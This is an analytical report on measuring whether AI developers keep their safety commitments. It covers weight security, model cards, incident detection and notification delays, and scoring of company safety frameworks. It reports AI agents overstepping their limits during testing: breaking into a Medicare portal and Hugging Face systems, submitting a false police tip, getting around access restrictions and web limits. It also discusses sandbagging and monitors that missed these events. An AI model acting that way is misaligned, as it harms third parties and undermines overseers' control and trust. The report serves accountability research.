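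Outsiders hear almost nothing about runs that a company abandoned, or about warning signs that staff noticed and decided to accept.

### The security of model weights

The promise to protect model weights applies from the start of training. It is hard to check because the details that would convince an outsider, such as which machines hold the weights, which employees can access them and what software monitors the traffic, would also help a thief look for the weakest point.

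Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security is sufficient to meet its commitments, while giving its government the details privately, including its level on a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND. Some companies have already named their RAND level in their safety frameworks. The public statement is only an assurance, but it is specific enough for the government to compare with the private details.

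Wan and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen developers described measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. In the earlier White House study, most companies scored zero for weight security. The two results do not show how much disclosure improved, because the index covers a different set of companies and asks one question where the earlier study asked three. The index team does say that some companies made new disclosures because of the index.

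A company could publish the security level it claims, the date on which outside specialists last tried to break in, the name of their firm, and whether it has fixed the problems they found. These facts would help an assessor but be nearly useless to a thief, and an indicator could include them without requiring the company to disclose what the problems were. They would not reveal a theft that the company itself had failed to notice.

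### Internal deployment

Most indicators cannot detect internal deployment because they depend on a model's release. A company publishes a model card when the model comes out, and the transparency index scores flagship models that companies have released. If employees used a model for a year and the company never released it, there might be no card to score.

A card may also poorly describe the version that employees use, which can have fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic likewise runs its cybersecurity tests without the cyber safeguards it puts on released models, and describes this as standard practice.

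Companies have begun to disclose more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers Claude's behaviour in tests and internal use, whether or not a release was due. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. It also publishes a card for each release and risk reports every three to six months.

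OpenAI's disclosures have also focused on incidents. In September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation".

These reports are valuable, but they mostly cover what went wrong. A reader cannot learn from them how many employees or agents use an unreleased model, what systems it can reach or what work it does unsupervised. Seven of the thirteen developers in the index describe the stages of a release. Google, for example, writes that deployment "may start with testing internally", which gives the order of events but no dates.

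Assessors can check whether a company publishes risk assessments on a fixed schedule, because scheduled reports can cover models that have no release date. A stricter measure is the number of days from a model's first use by employees outside the team that built it to the first published assessment of its risks. Assessors could calculate this only if companies disclosed when that use began.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for controls during training as well as deployment. It also says companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which would apply even to a model that is never released.

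### Release

Companies have promised to test their major models and publish the findings at release. The model card is the main evidence of whether they did, and its timing and content need separate indicators.

To score timing, an assessor checks whether the model's card was available on the day of release. The rubric has to define that day, because a company may let selected customers use a model weeks before the general public. The first day any outside customer can use the model is the safer choice, because by then the company has accepted the risk. If the rubric used the date of general release instead, a company could call its launch a preview and delay the card. A late card may also break the company's own published policy.

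Wan and colleagues found that developers published far more about what their models can do than about the risks they pose. Twelve of the thirteen developers published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. According to the researchers, this is because capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

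Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because only IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, even though a model that has seen the questions will score better than it should. Eight developers listed the safeguards they had added to their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well the safeguards work.

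A card also shows little about how hard the testers tried. A low score on a dangerous task might mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused to answer, or that it performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule out refusal and sandbagging. An indicator can record whether the card explains how they did so, and how long outside testers had with the model. Five developers named the outside parties they contract to evaluate risks, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

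Cards also go out of date. All thirteen developers keep a public log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not disclosed how they number and retire versions of a model. Months after release, it may be hard to tell whether the card still describes the model customers are using.

### Use after release

Companies have promised that after releasing a model they will monitor whether its safeguards remain adequate and encourage people to report flaws. The transparency index has seven indicators for these promises, including a bug bounty, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and the reporting of security incidents and misuse. Companies averaged 43% on these indicators, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, so an outsider who learns of fifty cases of misuse can't tell whether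 that is a lot relative to total use.

Incidents can also show how quickly a company reacts. Time to detection is the number of days between an event and the company's discovery of it. Time to notification is the time from that discovery until the company tells those affected. Two incidents from 2026 illustrate both measures. They happened during the companies' own training or testing, not during customer use, which is a reason to apply these indicators at every stage.

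#### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency that owns the portal, that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

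The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age assembled these dates from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

#### The police tip

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a tip from an imaginary witness who recalled "someone matching the description", although the site had given no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not forbid submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police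 a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), but this date is less certain because Novaknown is a small news site.

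| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company discovered it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to detection | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Time to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

#### What the delays show

The total delays were almost the same, but the companies were slow at different points. OpenAI discovered its incident sooner, then took about a month to tell the agency. Anthropic took longer to notice its incident but told the police within days. Philadelphia police called the whole delay "unacceptable". Slow detection calls for better monitoring and slow notification calls for a firmer rule about when to make contact, so a single figure for the time from incident to notification would hide which remedy is needed.

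OpenAI's explanation is that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which puts the total delay at 84 days because the prime minister dated the breach to 18 June. (It was still 18 June in the United States.)

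A rubric also has to specify what counts as notification. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The company is responsible for its choice of address but not for the government's internal delays, so the fairest rule may be to count notification as complete when the message reaches a contact whose job is to handle incidents.

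The date of an incident is easier to verify than the date the company discovered it, which usually depends on the company's word. Philadelphia police found the false tip in their own records, so the date of that event doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. A company could shorten its time to notification by treating an incident as discovered only when its investigation ends, so a rubric should use the date of the first internal record of the event.

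Neither company caught its incident as it happened. After the police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is a rare public admission that a safeguard may not have been adequate. The Seoul signatories promised to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate.

#### When more disclosure looks worse

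How many incidents a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks for them. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and encouraged other companies to do similar reviews.

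In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone undetected for at least six months. It then ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up no other case of similar or worse severity.

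A search of 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000, and a second search of 481 million found four, or one in 120 million. The rates differ more than 2,500-fold, with almost no change in what Claude had done, because the first search concentrated on tests where Claude might have had internet access and the second covered nearly everything. Neither the number of incidents nor the rate is a sound basis for comparing companies.

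The count also depends on what a company considers serious. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its October report, including the police tip, significantly less severe than the four break-ins. The September finding that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity" therefore doesn't limit how many less severe cases there could have been.

According to Mascellino, three of the six companies that signed the White House accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents of this kind by the time they signed. A simple count of disclosed incidents would rank those three below Google, Nvidia and xAI, whether or not Google, Nvidia and xAI had looked for any. It would also discourage companies from looking.

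Assessors can avoid this by scoring a company's search for incidents separately from the incidents it finds. They can ask whether the company has reviewed its records, how many it covered, how it chose them, and how serious an incident must be before the company discloses it. A company should get credit for answering these questions, but that credit should not cancel out the incidents. If a model breaks into a government portal, that is still a failure of control even when the company reports it candidly.

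### Disclosure from data to downstream use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index groups its 100 indicators by their place in the supply chain. Overall, it shows that companies disclose less about the early stages than about the later ones.

| Part of the supply chain | Indicators | Average points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, compute and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model: abilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
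| Downstream: use, monitoring and policies | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have more use for the information than consumers do.

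The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes in the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the old ones stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria but still describes the lower scores as a significant decrease in transparency.

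There is some direct evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta fell from 60 points to 31, and Mistral lost 37 points. These drops seem too large to be explained by new questions, since Amazon lost only two points. A fair measure of the trend would compare scores on the nine unchanged indicators for the companies scored in both years.

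Participation affects the scores as well. In 2024, fourteen companies wrote reports for the index. In 2025, only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Companies could respond to their provisional scores, and doing so raised the average score by nearly ten points. A ten-point gap between two companies may reflect how much effort each put into responding.

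Two members of the team scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4%, compared with 75.6% in the White House study. Finding the evidence was a bigger problem than judging it. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for eight. Some of what it found was irrelevant, so people still had to check it. Some of the zeros in any study of public documents are therefore probably cases where the researchers missed the evidence.

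### Indicators and blind spots by stage

Assessors can score most of the indicators below from public documents, but those on internal use and detection depend on dates that often only the company knows.

| Stage | Indicator | Evidence an outsider can get | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Does the company name a capability at which it would stop? | Safety framework | Stricter thresholds it rejected; projects it dropped |
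| Training | Does it state when and how it tested for dangerous capabilities during training? | Model card; outside estimates of compute | Abandoned runs; warnings that staff accepted |
| Training and after: weight security | Does it publish its security level and the date of the last outside test? | Safety framework; company statements | Details of the defences; thefts nobody noticed |
| Internal deployment | Does it publish risk assessments on a fixed schedule? How many days pass between first internal use and the first assessment? | Periodic risk reports; incident reports | Which unreleased models staff use, for what, and with what access |
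| Release | Is the model card out by the first day of outside use? Does it include the results of risk tests? | Model card; release announcement | How hard the testers tried; results left out |
| Use after release | How many days pass before the company detects an incident, and how many more before it tells those affected? | Company reports; records of the affected organisation | Incidents nobody looked for; the true date of discovery |

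## Scoring the safety frameworks that companies agreed to write

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which outsiders can read in full. Researchers have asked whether each company has published one, whether it contains what the company promised, and whether following it would reduce risk. The answers can differ for the same company. Meta has published a framework and fell short on a watchdog's check of its contents, but then earned one of the two highest scores for risk analysis in a later study.

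The answer to the first question was still twelve of the twenty signatories at METR's last full comparison, in December 2025.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called the capability threshold.

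OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons have two thresholds. A model reaches the first, "High", if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing such a model. A model reaches the second, "Critical", if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

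METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would call for new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of the model | 12 | None |
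| Halting deployment | When it would hold back a model | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation | How tests will bring out everything the model can do | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside | 12 | None |
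| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | None |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have frameworks with all nine elements. The three elements that every framework shares are the easiest to cover in general terms. Fewer frameworks include conditions for halting development, although a promise to halt is the strongest commitment in the Seoul text.

The frameworks cover many of the same risks. Every company except Cohere names biological or chemical weapons, and most name cyberattacks. Half include the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's framework covers more familiar problems, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

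Companies that name the same danger can still set different thresholds for it. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. A dangerous model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Meta's if its rivals were just as dangerous.

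METR recorded whether each element was present and quoted the relevant passages. It did not grade them, so a vague paragraph on accountability counts the same as a detailed one.

### Checking the contents against a list

Researchers were comparing company policies with an official list of practices before companies made the Seoul commitments. On 27 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice for developers. A team at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence checked whether six companies' policies that month included the practices in the guide, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Because the guide was only days old, the comparison could show where companies stood at the start but not whether they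 had kept a promise.

By February 2025, the companies' promise to write safety frameworks could be checked. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker (2025) graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories on their progress on five components of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

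METR's list also has six original signatories without a framework for severe risks, counting IBM and Samsung. If these were the companies that got an F, four others, including Meta and xAI, had published a framework but left out at least one component. The remaining six had covered every component and still got no better than a B-. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, so a company could evidently get credit for covering a component without covering it well.

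The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. The caution is sensible, because readers cannot tell from a single letter grade whether a company lost marks for its wording or its conduct.

Some of the wording was also hard to grade. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul promise has no exception for the cost of safeguards or for what competitors do. Both companies would pass if graded on whether they described safeguards, but might fail if graded on whether they made a binding commitment.

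### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

Answering the third question, whether a framework would reduce risk if the company followed it, requires a standard other than the promise itself, and several researchers have proposed one. In 2024, for example, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, including credibility and outside scrutiny, and grades from A to F. They did not use it to grade any company.

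Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI derived 65 criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They scored each of the twelve frameworks available in October 2025 on all 65. They published the study in December 2025 and later revised it under the title *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The researchers describe risk management in older industries as starting from a risk tolerance, the most risk an organisation is willing to accept. One of their examples is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The company then chooses a measurable warning sign, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, and decides how good its safeguards must be when the model reaches a given score. It might require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. Finally,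 it has to show that the score and safeguard thresholds together keep the risk below the tolerance.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15) covers the tolerance, the thresholds and the policy for halting development.
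- Risk treatment (21) covers the safeguards and the tests that show whether they are needed and whether they work.
- Risk governance (20) covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks the work.

A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 50% meant the company had addressed the criterion adequately but left important gaps. On a few criteria, a strong outside check could substitute for strong internal work, so the researchers took the higher of the two scores.

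One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This is a weaker check than the independent double scoring in Wang and colleagues' White House study. However, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons and the relevant passages for every score, so readers can contest any score.

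The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third-place result deserves less weight than the others.

### The scores

The table shows the percentages from the study's full score table.

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 39 | 38 | 25 | 32 |
| G42 | 25 | 42 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
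| Meta | 22 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 18 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 27 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 17 | 19 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Best score on every criterion | 52 | 78 | 54 | 30 | 47 |

The median total score is 18.5%. Small gaps between companies mean little, partly because the two versions of the study differ in places. On the policy for halting development, the score table gives Meta 75% and OpenAI 25%, but the revised text gives both 50%. Anthropic's four dimension scores average 34%, one percentage point below its published total.

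Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. They also did relatively well on security, though scores varied widely. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

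The worst results came on these points:

- No company gave a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.
- No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, and most scored zero.
- No company committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.
- The median score was 6% for safeguards against loss of control, in which a model acts dangerously on its own rather than through human misuse.

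OpenAI would have scored higher on unknown risks under an earlier version of its framework, which included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of danger. The low scores therefore can't all be due to a lack of ideas.

The results also show how much METR's simpler count leaves out. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks, yet the median score for governance was 20%. METR credits nine companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, with setting out when they will test their models. Those three scored zero for evaluation frequency because Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule of repeated tests. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

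More recent frameworks seem to have some of the same gaps. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but concluded that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute has used SaferAI's ratings in its index before, so this is not entirely independent confirmation.

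### One criterion, two companies

The first criterion on risk tolerance is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each domain. The company can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

Meta scored highest, at 75%. For each domain, it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent. In cybersecurity, one such outcome is widespread economic damage to people or companies through large-scale fraud and scams.

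Google DeepMind scored 10%. It wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". It also declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, saying its thresholds there were exploratory.

To find how much this matters to the total, one multiplies the weights at each level. The criterion makes up a third of the group on defining a tolerance. That group is 80% of the section on setting a tolerance, which is 35% of the analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total:

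1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

The 65-point difference between the two companies on this criterion therefore accounts for about 1.5 points of Meta's two-point lead over Google DeepMind in the total score.

Meta seems to deserve a higher score than Google DeepMind, since its list is much more informative than Google DeepMind's phrase. But 75% is generous, because the criterion requires a maximum amount of risk, and Meta names the outcomes it wants to prevent without saying how large a chance of them it would accept. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but scored only 50% because it gave no tolerance for loss of control. Another scorer could reasonably have put xAI above Meta.

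First place is just as sensitive, because Anthropic and OpenAI finished only one or two points apart. Evaluation frequency alone is worth 1.25 points of the total, and Anthropic scored 100% on it while OpenAI scored zero.

### A framework made of everyone's best parts

Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest scores that any of the twelve frameworks received on each criterion. A framework with all these scores would get 52%, or 51% according to the revised text. This is nearly three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. But even this combined framework would barely pass the score for adequate treatment with important gaps.

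Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the combined framework scores 78% and the median company 20%. In risk analysis the figures are only 30% and 17%. The researchers suggest that the two areas pose different kinds of problem. AI companies could appoint risk officers, board committees and internal auditors now, as banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long done. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a sound risk tolerance for an advanced model.

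The calculation has two weaknesses. Taking the highest of twelve scores favours whichever company the scorers judged most leniently, so the ceiling is probably somewhat too high. The best provisions may also conflict. One company might rely on a strong board committee and another on a powerful risk officer, and a company with both could struggle to say who decides.

Companies outside the leading group hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. The researchers define that group as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. G42 has the only well-developed risk committee at management level, and Nvidia scored highest on risk culture, partly for committing to regular safety drills. The leading companies could learn from these practices, but the researchers also suggest that companies far from the frontier may promise strict measures because they do not expect to need them soon.

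### Do the standards fit a young field?

Companies in aviation and nuclear power have decades of accidents and operating records to learn from, but AI companies published the first frontier safety framework only in September 2023. Low scores against those industries' standards might only reflect how new the field is.

Stelling and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expected low scores in a field this young, and they acknowledge that managing AI risks may require methods that do not yet exist. But they think AI needs more planning than the older industries did. Those industries became safer gradually by learning from failures, and even the worst nuclear accidents caused geographically limited damage. An engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control might be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first disaster. Models may also gain abilities suddenly, and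 competition gives companies strong reasons to release them quickly.

Their reply is convincing on governance, because a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or let outside testers publish their findings. Yet the median score for appointing a risk officer was zero, and every company scored zero on letting testers publish. The reply is less convincing on numerical risk tolerances. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps. Nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with advanced AI, so a company that published a precise probability would mostly be guessing.

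However, these difficult criteria explain very little of the low scores. Five of the 65 criteria explicitly require numerical tolerances or thresholds, and together they make up about 8.6% of the total weight. Without them, Anthropic's score would rise from 34% to only about 37%.

Another dispute is over how a company should respond to competitors with weaker safeguards. The version of Anthropic's framework that the researchers scored allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had built a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. The researchers mark down such clauses because each company's standards could then fall with everyone else's. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carried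 on with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, but the criteria reflect only the first, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI about competition will lose marks for that as well as for any carelessness.

How strict the standards should be also depends on what frameworks are for. Phrases like "we may consider" are natural in a framework that helps a company work out its ideas, but they are a serious flaw in one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues do not choose between these purposes, though they find that current frameworks are better suited to working out ideas. There is a strong case for holding the Seoul signatories' frameworks to the accountability purpose, because accountability and transparency were two of the three outcomes they agreed to.

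### The company behind the document

Stelling and colleagues excluded model cards and research papers because including them would have favoured large companies that publish a lot, and because a good test of one model does not commit a company to repeating it. As with the White House scores, a company can have good practices and a poor score. For example, Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance and G42 scored 42%, but this does not establish that Google DeepMind makes worse decisions.

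The researchers suggest, in partial defence, that a safety team that can't get strong commitments into a public document may also lack influence over decisions. This is plausible, but companies have a reason to commit to less in writing than they do in practice. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might remove a specific promise even if the company intended to keep it.

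A high score does not show that the safeguards work. Amazon earned a high mark for describing its encryption in detail, without anyone testing it by trying to steal a model. Scores also go out of date quickly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic replaced the study's top-scoring framework with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

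The scores don't measure whether a company follows its written framework. xAI tied for the highest score, 75%, for its commitment to tell the public about the risks of its models, even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025.

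## Checking whether companies keep to their own frameworks

Follow-through is whether a company did what it promised, regardless of how good the promise was. It needs its own indicators because a company can keep a weak framework perfectly or ignore a strong one. To test it, an assessor establishes how the promise was worded on a given date, finds the event that triggered the duty, and compares the wording with what the company did and when.

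Companies revise their policies, so the assessor needs a dated copy. The assessor also has to confirm that the company made the promise. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, it did not break the White House promise to publish such reports, because it had never signed the White House commitments. It had signed at Seoul, where companies agreed to disclose what their models can do and which uses are inappropriate (Fortune, 2025).

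The trigger for a commitment may be a date, a release or a test result. Dates are easy to check, but it can be hard to tell when a release happened. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a week in which users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. Test results are the hardest to check, because the company usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

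### xAI's missed date and missed limit

In February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, xAI published an eight-page draft, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. It set a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project noticed the day had passed without one. xAI published a fuller framework in August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. Missing the May deadline was a clear breach, since xAI chose the date itself.

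xAI's August framework was unusual in setting a numerical limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Model Republic, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

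Model Republic objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. That is a good argument about safety, but whether xAI kept its commitment depends on whether the framework exempted coding models when xAI released this one. If the framework stated the limit without an exemption, as Model Republic's description suggests, xAI broke its own rule within a week of publishing it.

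### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another model for programmers, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model launched with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one test, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor.

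Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires the company, among other things, to have safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The cybersecurity safeguards in the system card, such as monitoring conversations and tracking suspicious accounts, mainly target people who misuse the model.

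OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified the intent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

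The timing counts against OpenAI because the public had only the ambiguous text until the company published the clarification with the model. A company may explain what it meant, but an assessor who accepts an explanation issued on release day lets the company choose the meaning after it knows which one it needs.

Whether the model had long-range autonomy is less clear, so "disputed" is a fairer score here than "broken". OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. In its system card, it describes the network attack results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", which fits poorly with its defence. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set of tests by the security company Irregular.

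### The threshold for halting development

The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were.

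The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped development. For a model at its Critical threshold, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model can reach this threshold in cybersecurity in two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help.
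- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

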